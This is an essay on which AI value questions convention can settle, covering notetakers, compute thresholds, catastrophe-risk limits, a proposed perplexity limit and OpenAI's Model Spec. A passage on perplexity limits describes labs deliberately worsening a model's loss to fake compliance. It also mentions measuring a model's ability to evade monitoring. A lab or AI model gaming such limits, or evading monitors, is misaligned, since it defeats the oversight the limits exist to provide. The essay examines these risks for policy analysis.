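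Chatbots also correct their users by refusing requests or pointing out that a remark is hurtful. Leibo and colleagues think a teaching system could reasonably do this with disruptive children, but they find the idea of a government requiring all chatbots to rebuke impolite speech "relatively dystopian". A company that chose the same policy for a billion people would raise much the same worry, and voters could not remove it.

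### Does getting used to a default count as agreeing?

Imagine that, some years from now, AI notetakers join most business calls automatically. Nobody announces them and hardly anyone objects.

Nobody agreed to this, but on Lewis's theory a convention needs no agreement. It does require that people have reason to conform because others do. A host who never opens her settings would have a notetaker even if every other host turned theirs off, so she has one because of the software's default setting rather than because she expects other hosts to have one. Some of the people she records would also be glad if she turned hers off, even if all the other hosts kept theirs on. The practice therefore fails the condition that everyone wants everyone else to conform, as the price war did.

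The email greeting is a better example of a convention. Once most emails open with one, leaving it out seems curt, so each writer has a reason to include it because others do. Lewis's account of precedent explains this well. A default made one greeting stand out, people came to expect it, and they may now keep using it even if the company changes the software. So people can turn a default into a convention by getting used to it, at least where the default was harmless to begin with.

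Gilbert's theory requires more, because people must express to one another that they are ready to accept a rule together. A host who leaves a setting alone expresses very little, since the others on the call can't tell whether she chose it. If a manager proposes using a notetaker from now on and her whole team says yes, they have made a joint commitment, and a member who quietly disabled it would owe the rest an explanation. Gilbert allows larger populations to express their readiness gradually through what they do. But when software does most of those things for them, their conduct is poor evidence that they are ready.

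In Valentini's theory, people have a duty to respect others' commitment to a practice, and being committed means keeping to it even when it is inconvenient. Many defaults last because changing them is inconvenient. Someone who would turn off the notetaker if the button were easier to find has no commitment for others to respect. But a deaf employee who relies on the transcripts may become deeply committed to having them, and her colleagues then have a reason to respect her commitment that they wouldn't have if nobody had thought about the setting. She still has to tell a newcomer to the call about the recording, because the duty covers only morally permissible commitments.

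## Default thresholds

Some defaults are numbers. Suppose an assistant that shops for its user may spend up to £50 at a time without asking her. Three questions lie behind that figure:

1. *Does there need to be a line?* Yes, whatever people accept. A user who asks for a birthday present hasn't agreed to let the assistant empty her bank account.
2. *What should the line measure?* Price is the obvious choice, but a £40 ticket that she can't return may do her more harm than a £200 coat that she can. Which measure follows the harm more closely is largely a matter of fact.
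3. *Where should the line fall?* £50 will do, and so would £40 or £60.

Only the choice of where to draw the line resembles choosing a side of the road. For a spending limit the resemblance is slight, because one user can set hers at £60 while her neighbour keeps hers at £50. A shared limit becomes useful when other people rely on it. If every assistant asks its user about purchases over £50, a shop that receives an order for £300 can assume that a person approved it. Even then, agreement can settle the exact limit only if everyone gains more from sharing one than they lose from its being set at one amount rather than another.

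### The zone of acceptable lines

Imagine two countries, North and South, whose regulators must decide how large an AI model has to be before its developer submits it for testing. North has few inspectors and wants to test only the largest models. South worries about smaller ones too. If they adopt different lines, developers face two sets of rules and neither regulator can rely on the other's tests. The table gives invented figures for what each regulator loses in all:

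| | Loss to North | Loss to South |
|---|---|---|
| **Both use the high line** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both use the middle line** | 2 | 2 |
| **Both use the low line** | 5 | 1 |
| **They use different lines** | 4 | 4 |

Both regulators lose less than 4 under either the high or the middle line, so in Gaus's terms these two lines make up the eligible set. North loses 5 under the low line and could cut that to 4 by going its own way, so even a treaty that named the low line would not hold for long.

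The two eligible lines give the regulators the same combined loss of 4, but North prefers the high line and South the middle one. This is an impure coordination problem, and whichever of the two lines the regulators come to share is the right one for developers to follow.

In general, a line *x* lies in the zone of acceptable lines if, for everyone *i* whom it affects,

*L*ᵢ(*x*) < *D*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ(*x*) is what *i* loses when everyone uses that line and *D*ᵢ is what *i* loses when people use different ones. The zone grows and shrinks with *D*. If we keep the other figures and change only the cost of using different lines, we get:

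| Cost to each regulator of using different lines | Acceptable lines |
|---|---|
| **6** | High, middle and low |
| **4** | High and middle |
| **2.5** | Middle |
| **1.5** | None |

At 2.5, the regulators still need to use the same threshold, but only one works, so their agreement doesn't determine which one is correct. At 1.5, each regulator does better with its own threshold.

The condition covers people who have no say in the decision. Suppose the high line exposes the public to untested models and does them 6 units of harm, while two different lines would do them 4. The high line then fails the condition, even though both regulators were content with it.

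### Conspicuous lines

People inside the zone still have to settle on the same line, and they may not be able to discuss it. Schelling studied this problem in limited wars, where enemies may both want to hold back but can't easily negotiate. One of his examples was poison gas, which both sides in the Second World War had but didn't use on the battlefields of Europe. They could have used it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and Schelling granted that some such rule might have made more sense. But a general who sees the enemy fire a few gas shells can't tell which rule the enemy is following, so he can't follow it too. A rule of "no gas" is easier to recognize because neither side has to guess how much is allowed, where or when. This matters when a failed first attempt may ruin the chance of any limit.

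Numbers can also stand out. Schelling asked about forty people to name an amount of money, which they would win if they all named the same one. Twelve said a million dollars, and only three gave a figure that wasn't a power of ten. He remarked that a car dealer who quotes $2,507.63 as his lowest price invites the customer to ask for $7.63 off. Once they start haggling over the odd dollars, $2,500 is the first obvious place to stop.

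A round number attracts people for reasons unrelated to its merits. If the acceptable speeds for a stretch of road run from 43 to 58, people will probably choose 50, which is as good as any. They may also choose 50 when the acceptable speeds run only from 43 to 48, and then they would be wrong. The European code's limit of 200 tokens for watermarking text is a harmless round number. Which numbers seem round also depends on how people count. Engineers who preferred powers of two might find 2⁸⁶ (about 7.7 × 10²⁵) a natural limit on the number of operations used to train a model, though legislators have shown no interest in it.

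### Training compute

Legislators chose thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ of these a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 2,900 chips would need 100 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 29,000 chips would need the same time to perform 10²⁶. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

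| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line** | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| **Status** | Duties since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| **Main duties above the line** | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Report incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety plan | Similar to California's |

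European enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

Lawmakers had different reasons for the two figures. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Commission explained that 10²⁵ would capture the most advanced models of the day, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure comes from an executive order that President Biden had signed two months earlier. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any known model had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the number. Neither side chose the geometric midpoint, which is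 about 3 × 10²⁵.

The EU's compute threshold is a default. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations carries systemic risk, but its developer may argue otherwise, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the threshold. The exact threshold matters less because misclassifications can be corrected.

If legislators leave a compute threshold unchanged, models can also become more capable over time without crossing it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which amounts to a tenfold drop in 27 months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would have taken about 10²⁵ in January 2026, when California's law came into force.

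On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave evidence that this has happened. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He said a rule that relied on 10²⁶ alone would miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'.

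The disclosure covers only "most" models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. backslashN is pessimistic about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because if dangerous models need less compute than people thought, developers may be able to train them on unmonitored clusters.

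Discoveries like McCandlish's are a reason to doubt that 10²⁶ is the right threshold. A developer who learns that a model just under that threshold is dangerous also has a reason to test it immediately, whatever other developers do, whereas a driver can't safely switch sides of the road alone.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below what leading models use, and that it could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. McCandlish's figures cast doubt on the comparison with leading models, at least for Anthropic. The complaint about costs doesn't depend on that comparison, although a revenue test like California's would address much of it. The remaining disagreement is about how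 many harmless models are worth inspecting to catch a dangerous one, which depends on facts about models and on how people weigh inspecting harmless models against missing dangerous ones.

Sharing a threshold brings less benefit here than sharing a side of the road, because a developer can obey both Europe and California by meeting the stricter demand at each point, while a driver can't keep left and right at once. Europe and California have used different thresholds throughout 2026 without any harm comparable to a crash. In terms of North and South, the loss from using different thresholds may be nearer 1.5 than 4. If so, few thresholds or none are acceptable merely because people share them, and the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ has to depend mostly on which models each would cover.

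### A tolerable chance of catastrophe

Compute thresholds determine which models get a closer look. Some proposals would go further and cap the chance of catastrophe a developer may impose on everyone else. Safety regulators already use such figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

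These are round numbers too, and nobody could justify choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 11,000. But the choice between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 matters a great deal. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means a million expected deaths a year, while a chance of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000. It is hard to see how the benefits of a shared figure could outweigh a difference of 900,000 expected deaths a year.

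Small figures add up as well. If five developers each run a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for twenty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Even if every developer sincerely accepted the figure and kept to it, the world would still face a danger that hardly anyone would call tolerable.

People also gain very different amounts from taking the risk. Suppose that a risk of 1 in a million costs anyone the equivalent of £1, so that 1 in 1,000 costs £1,000. An investor who gains £20,000 a year from AI comes out £19,000 ahead. A herdsman who gains £10 from it loses £990, and he would break even only at 1 in 100,000. If investors and developers all agree on 1 in 1,000, their agreement does not improve his position, so he has the same complaint as before. They could compensate him, or ask for his consent and accept a refusal, but both work differently from convention.

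When some people impose a danger on others, the zone test has to measure losses from a starting point at which nobody is already wronging the people endangered. If developers would run a risk of 1 in 20 without any rule, the herdsman has reason to prefer a shared limit of 1 in 1,000 to no limit, so the limit looks acceptable by the inequality. But this shows only that his position without a rule is terrible, like that of the yellows who settle for 3 because otherwise they get nothing.

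Convention does settle some details, such as whether a limit applies per year or per model. For a developer who releases ten models a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is equivalent to a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model. Either way of counting works if everyone knows which one is in use.

### A yardstick for limiting AI capability

Nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so laboratories that want to agree on limits need something they can measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only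 after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product, 1/256, is the probability it gave the whole text, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

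Pachocki argues that AI systems get their intelligence from being trained to predict well, and that most other methods only harness it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. He would like developers to promise not to cross a first limit until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

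Some of the difficulties with this are conventional and easy to solve. Companies cut text into tokens differently. If another company's software divides the same text into eight tokens, and its model also gives the whole text a probability of 1/256, the perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, so the score has halved although the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and they are right, since one can measure loss per character instead. The laboratories would also need to test on the same texts, and almost any large, varied and secret collection would do if they all used it.

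Whether perplexity tracks the thing people want to limit is a question of a different kind. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December, praising loss as a research tool and naming three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared the losses that OpenAI had published with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

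| | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | About 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | About 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. Even if every laboratory agreed to measure capability by perplexity, o3 would still be better than GPT-4.5 at the tasks in the index.

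These comparisons come from a period in which pretraining changed little. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. Lorica adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. So Pachocki may be right about what drives the largest advances, and Kaplan may be right that a model can improve a great deal without improvements in loss. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

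Even a measure that tracks capability well may stop doing so once people use it as a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Kaplan likewise thinks a laboratory could worsen its loss with almost no harm to the model. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, though he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. The convention of driving on one side of the road avoids this problem because drivers have no comparable reason to fake compliance.

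Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a way to report the last of these, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

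Facts don't settle the whole choice. The capability index depends on a choice of benchmarks, and people who most fear biological weapons will want a different measure from people who fear that AI will start improving itself without oversight. Each laboratory also has a stake in which measure wins. A shared limit would matter more to laboratories than a shared compute threshold matters to regulators, because a laboratory that stops alone falls behind. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But if each laboratory would most like to carry on while the others stop, agreeing on a measure won't hold them to it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that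 broke it. Davidmanheim would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. Like "no gas", a full stop is easy to recognize and needs no measure, but it would set the laboratories back far more than any of the other limits.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit. They expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms that they can't use until the limit ends, which could then cause a sudden jump. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. But they judge that a flawed limit would give people more time and could be amended, and that having some standard would make it easier to add a better one. In effect they place perplexity inside the zone, as a poor measure that is better than none. If Kaplan's worry about reinforcement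 learning is right, a limit on perplexity alone could fall outside the zone, because it might leave people in more danger than no limit would. Which of them is right depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model whose pretraining has stopped improving, and on how often it goes wrong. Laboratories can test both experimentally.

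## How many value questions about AI are conventional

Nobody seems to have published a count of the value questions about AI that agreement could settle, though a thorough search might find one. A count would require a list of questions, and the length of that list would depend on how finely the questions were divided. For example, "How should offices use AI notetakers?" could count as one question or be split into fifty.

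Two other choices affect the number even more. The first is whether to count a question that custom can only partly settle. Custom can settle how a host asks people for consent to a recording but not whether she needs it, so whether the question about AI notetakers counts depends on this choice. The second is which theory of morality to adopt. Someone who thinks that nothing is right or wrong until people accept it will count nearly every value question as conventional.

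### If morality itself rests on agreement

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman took roughly that view. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) he argued that morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. Each intends to follow certain rules on the understanding that the others intend the same. Harman thought a claim about what someone morally ought to do makes sense only in relation to such an agreement.

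Harman supported this by explaining why most people think it is much worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. He explained the view as the result of bargaining between people with unequal resources. Suppose A owns 100 and B owns 10. A rule against theft protects both of them. A rule that the richer person must give away half the difference would cost A 45, so A has no reason to accept it. People in these positions will settle on a strict ban on harm and a weak duty to help, which matches most people's morality.

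If Harman is right, almost every moral question about AI is conventional. In a society that had agreed that chatbots may pose as people, a chatbot that did so would wrong nobody. Agreement could not change facts, such as whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, but it would determine what people ought to do about them.

Critics reply that agreements can be wicked. One of Harman's own examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, a firm that raised him to respect only its members. Harman thought it odd to say that this man ought not to kill, since he has never shared the understanding that would give him a reason not to. Other people can still call him an enemy and stop him. Many readers will think that he wrongs his victims whatever understanding he grew up with, and would say the same of a developer that had never accepted any limit on the dangers it may impose.

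Conventionalism also seems to make every reformer wrong, because reformers reject what their society accepts. A conventionalist can answer that reformers often show people that their own rules conflict, as abolitionists did with slaveholders who believed that all men are created equal. That answer covers many historical cases, but it doesn't apply to a reformer in a society whose rules are cruel but consistent.

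In practice, Harman's theory changes less than it might seem to. People who live under an agreement already have most of the answers. For example, their existing ban on lying settles whether a chatbot may deny being an AI, even though, on Harman's theory, the ban itself comes from agreement. The questions still open for them are mostly ones that Harman's opponents would also call conventional. The two sides differ most over dealings between groups that share no understanding, such as governments deciding how much danger one country's laboratories may impose on another's citizens. Harman's view implies that there is no right answer until the governments agree, while his opponents think the governments could agree on a wrong one.

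### If moral questions have answers beforehand

Utilitarians, Kantians and natural law theorists disagree about why lying is wrong, but most of them think that agreement isn't what makes it wrong. On their views, the wholly conventional questions about AI are mainly about signs and manners.

A strict utilitarian might go further and say that even a threshold has one best value, the one that does the least harm. But a utilitarian will still think that the right threshold for one regulator often depends on what the others use. Suppose a regulator loses 1 unit of value for each step away from the best threshold, and 5 units for using a different threshold from everyone else. If they all use a threshold two steps from the best, a regulator who moved to the best one alone would gain 2 units and lose 5, so she should stay where she is. They should all move together, though, if each would lose less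 than 2 units by switching.

When the possible thresholds differ by less than anyone can measure, the regulators have no usable reason to prefer one, and any of them is fine. Aquinas's *determinatio* supports a similar result for a different reason, which is that fixed principles can leave details open. People who believe that moral answers hold whether or not anyone accepts them can therefore still find that many questions are partly open.

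Opponents of these views point to how deeply people disagree about morality. Disagreement alone proves little, because people also disagree about what happens to the dead, and presumably some of them are mistaken. It would matter more if people still disagreed after learning all the facts and thinking as carefully as anyone can. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who believed in moral truths, conceded in *On What Matters* (2011) that it would be hard to keep believing in them if well-informed people who reasoned without distorting influences would not reach similar moral beliefs, but he argued that they would.

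### Gaus's middle position

Gaus agreed with Harman that a moral duty binds people only where their society has an actual rule. He also agreed with Harman's opponents that a rule can lack authority even if everyone follows it. On his theory, when the eligible set contains more than one rule, the correct answer is the one people actually accept.

The number of conventional value questions about AI depends on whom the questions concern, because a rule is eligible only if nobody it affects has good reason to reject it. Suppose a deaf employee has good reason to reject any rule that bans transcripts of meetings, and a colleague who has been stalked has good reason to reject any rule that allows them. Then no rule is eligible, so no rule about AI notetakers has authority over both of them. In another office, where nobody feels strongly, five rules may be eligible, and the same question can be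 conventional.

Sometimes everyone has reason to reject every possible rule but one. A ban on chatbots that pose as people may be an example. People would then bring the ban into force by accepting it, but they wouldn't be choosing it from several acceptable rules. A man fooled by such a chatbot before the ban existed could object to Gaus's theory on the same grounds as a torture victim in a society with no rule against torture.

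### The dispute over rational convergence

Parfit's hope that careful reasoners would end up agreeing has a counterpart in work on AI. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. According to the axiom, rational agents with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, will come to share one correct set of beliefs and values. Leibo and colleagues argue that much thinking about AI alignment relies on it. Their main example is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

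They treat the axiom as optional and compare it with Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Geometers who replaced that postulate did not fall into contradiction. They got the geometry of curved surfaces, which is more useful than Euclid's for navigating a globe. Leibo and colleagues think researchers can likewise build a theory of AI safety that takes disagreement as permanent, and they give several grounds for preferring one:

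1. Some disagreements persist when people get more education, information and time to think.
2. Children learn widely shared principles and local customs together, and adults punish breaches of both in the same way. So people can't reliably tell from inside their culture which rules are important and which are "silly".
3. People depend on inherited practices whose workings they don't understand, which suggests that cultures change by other means than argument.

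They conclude that designers of AI systems should ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. They argue that courts, legislatures, property rules and traffic laws hold a society together even when its members have very different values, and that AI systems should fit the norms of each community they work in.

The third ground has good support. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has described how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc before anyone eats it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves enough cyanide to make people ill years later. A visitor would probably have thought that a quicker recipe would be just as good if everyone used it, and would have been wrong. Anyone who calls a question conventional should therefore be ready to withdraw that judgment.

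The second ground is weaker. Leibo and colleagues regard Turiel's work on moral development as refuted, and they are right that in some places morality covers more than harm and fairness. But children's answers to Turiel's questions show that people have some ability to tell the two kinds of rule apart, even if they can't do so in the case of manioc.

A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can partly answer the complaint by saying that an AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and would not force them to agree elsewhere. But whoever works out what billions of people would wish for will do so with the assumptions of one culture.

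The number of conventional questions does not depend much on whether the axiom that perfect reasoners would converge is true. If it is true, perfect reasoners would agree that either side of the road will do, and would still need a convention. If it is false, a convention may still be unable to settle permanent disagreements. Leibo and colleagues mention a baker who refuses on religious grounds to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Unlike two diners who each prefer a different restaurant, the baker and the couple may each think the other's rule is worse than no rule at all. Permanent disagreement of this kind calls for a court or a vote rather than a convention.

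The axiom matters more for judging atrocities. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They think societies should defend the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that protects coexistence, without claiming that it is a timeless truth. This works as long as the crimes threaten coexistence. But they also say that a society can be stable because some people have no choice, or through inertia. A stable society may mistreat a minority too weak to disrupt it, and a theory that starts from stability gives little basis for objecting to that mistreatment.

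Their position on facts is also unclear. They do not assume that people will eventually agree on any kind of question, even factual ones, because standards of evidence differ between cultures. Yet they still separate disagreements that better information could resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and this distinction is enough to begin sorting questions.

### Twelve questions sorted

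The table below is the author's illustration of how the five questions about alternatives, acting alone, complaints, preferences and discoveries apply to twelve cases. It assumes that some things are wrong regardless of what people accept.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which sign marks AI-made content? | Provisionally conventional | Many signs would serve if readers met the same one everywhere |
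| Should an assistant say *du* or *Sie*? | Provisionally conventional | Only usage makes either word polite |
| Which of two AI agents gives way? | Provisionally conventional | Any rule that both follow prevents a jam |
| Must a writer disclose light AI edits? | Conventional within limits | Readers can get used to several rules, but no rule may mislead them about who wrote the text |
| Must a host announce a notetaker? | Conventional within limits | People must know about it, and custom can settle how they learn |
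| How much training compute should trigger testing? | Conventional within limits | Nearby figures do equally well, but facts about models exclude others |
| At what age may someone use adult settings? | Conventional within limits | Children need protection and adults need freedom, and several ages respect both |
| Whose instructions win, the user's or the deploying company's? | Conventional within limits | More than one order works if people know it, but none lets the company turn the assistant against its user |
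| May a chatbot deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks? | Not conventional | The person is deceived about something that matters to them, however many others approve |
| How great a risk of catastrophe is tolerable? | Not conventional | Those who bear the risk can still complain after developers agree |
| May an AI system help with mass-casualty weapons? | Not conventional | Agreement among companies and users gives the victims no protection |
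| Can an AI system itself be wronged? | Not conventional | The answer depends on what the system is and on which features of a being matter morally |

Giving way is the simplest of the new cases. Two delivery robots from different companies meet at a narrow door. If both go they jam, and if both wait nobody gets through. The rule could be that the robot with the lower registration number goes first, or that a robot leaving the building goes before one entering. Both rules prevent jams, but they divide the waiting differently. Suppose the robots meet 60 times a day and each wait lasts ten seconds. Under the first rule, the company that registered later loses ten minutes a day and the other loses nothing. Under the second, each loses about five minutes if its robots enter as often as they leave. The companies therefore face an impure coordination problem, and the second rule is a fairly obvious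 compromise. This verdict is provisional because a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should go first under any rule. It also covers only agents that compete for space or time. If "giving way" meant accepting a worse price for one's user, the user would have a more serious complaint than a short wait.

An age limit for adult settings resembles the age of majority, but part of the protection depends on companies using the same limit. If one company refuses violent role-play to anyone under 18 and a rival allows it from 16, a sixteen-year-old whom the first company turns away can open the rival's app. A shared limit of 17 or 18 could provide this protection, but a limit of 11 could not, even if every company adopted it.

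Companies that build products on somebody else's model need to know whether their instructions will hold. Suppose a bank deploys an assistant that discusses only banking, and a customer asks it for a poem. Nobody is wronged if the bank's instruction takes priority. Letting customers switch such restrictions off would also wrong nobody, provided banks knew this before they signed up. Banks and customers want different priority rules, so fairness matters, and the companies that write the rules have an interest in them. Whichever rule people are used to, the bank may not tell the assistant to hide a fee that the customer asks about.

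Compute thresholds barely belong in the middle group, because regulators gain so little from sharing one.

A laboratory that refuses to help with a mass-casualty weapon such as nerve gas does some good even if its rivals agree to help, because its refusal removes one source of help. No laboratory would be right to start helping because the others had. The issue can still look like a coordination problem from inside a company, since the customer can go to a rival. Catastrophic risk is also only partly a coordination problem. Leibo and colleagues observe that a campaign to prevent human extinction faces a start-up problem, in which everyone hesitates until others join, and a free-rider problem, in which each would rather leave the effort to others. People can solve the start-up problem by converging on a plan, but their agreement doesn't make the plan's level of risk acceptable to those who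 bear it.

Conventionalists and their opponents differ most on the last question in the table. A society that agreed that dogs feel nothing would be mistaken, and a society could also be mistaken in agreeing that AI systems have feelings or that they don't. On Harman's theory, beings that cannot bargain have no obvious place in the agreement, so their protection depends on whether those who can bargain care about them. Legal personality is a separate matter, since legislatures have granted it to companies without supposing that companies can suffer. They could grant it to AI systems or withhold it for reasons of convenience.

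The twelve verdicts give very different counts under different rules:

| What counts as a conventional question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the provisionally conventional ones | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Those that are conventional within limits as well | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Any question with an open part, however small | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Open parts, after splitting each of the five middle questions into a fixed part and an open part | 8 of 17 | 47% |
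| Every question that an agreement could settle on Harman's theory | 12 of 12 | 100% |

The figure in the third row is so high because even questions marked "not conventional" usually have a part that convention can settle. People can agree on a phrase that lets a user step out of a role-play and sincerely ask whether she is talking to a machine. They can choose to state a limit on catastrophic risk per year or per model. Teachers and companies can reasonably draw the line between a chemistry lesson and help with a weapon in slightly different places. Only the question of whether an AI system can be wronged seems to have no such part.

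The second row is the most useful for most purposes, because it includes a question only when acceptance can settle something people argue about. Its figure of 67 per cent is not an estimate for AI in general, because the twelve questions are not a random sample. Someone who listed twelve questions about weapons would get a figure near zero. The figure also depends on whether questions are weighted by how often they arise or by what is at stake. Every conversation in German involves a form of address and very few conversations concern nerve gas, but a mistake about nerve gas is far worse.

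### What OpenAI and Anthropic treat as adjustable

The companies that make AI models have to sort their own rules, and they do so mainly by who may change them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, combines a small set of hard rules with a larger set of defaults:

| | Who can override it | Examples |
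|---|---|---|
| **Hard rules** | Neither users nor developers | No help with making a bomb; extra safeguards for users under 18 |
| **User-level defaults** | Someone who gives an explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| **Guideline-level defaults** | Someone whose wishes are merely clear from the context | Tone and style |

If a user asks the model to insult her for fun, it usually will, although the Spec has a default against abuse.

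OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI kept objectivity as a stronger default. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, but the model should not infer from what she seems to like hearing that she wants one.

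This treatment of style leaves an assistant's tone largely to each user's preference. OpenAI also added a default that its models follow relevant social norms, which covers the conventional part of manners, such as whether to address a user's customers in German as *du* or *Sie*.

Whether the Spec fixes a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule is conventional, because a company can fix a conventional answer for the same reason that a government fixes which side of the road people drive on. Safeguards for teenagers, such as the ban on violent immersive role-play, cover ages 13 to 17, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). No user may change the limit of 18 in a conversation, although 17 might have done as well. The release notes also give an order of authority: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and a "developer" is a company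 that builds on the model. Users can't place themselves above the developer, yet several orders would have been reasonable.

Truthfulness is a default that a user can override, but that doesn't make it conventional. A user who asks for a persuasive essay without counterarguments knows what she is getting, so the essay doesn't deceive her. The essay is acceptable because she consented to it, not because a group settled on a custom.

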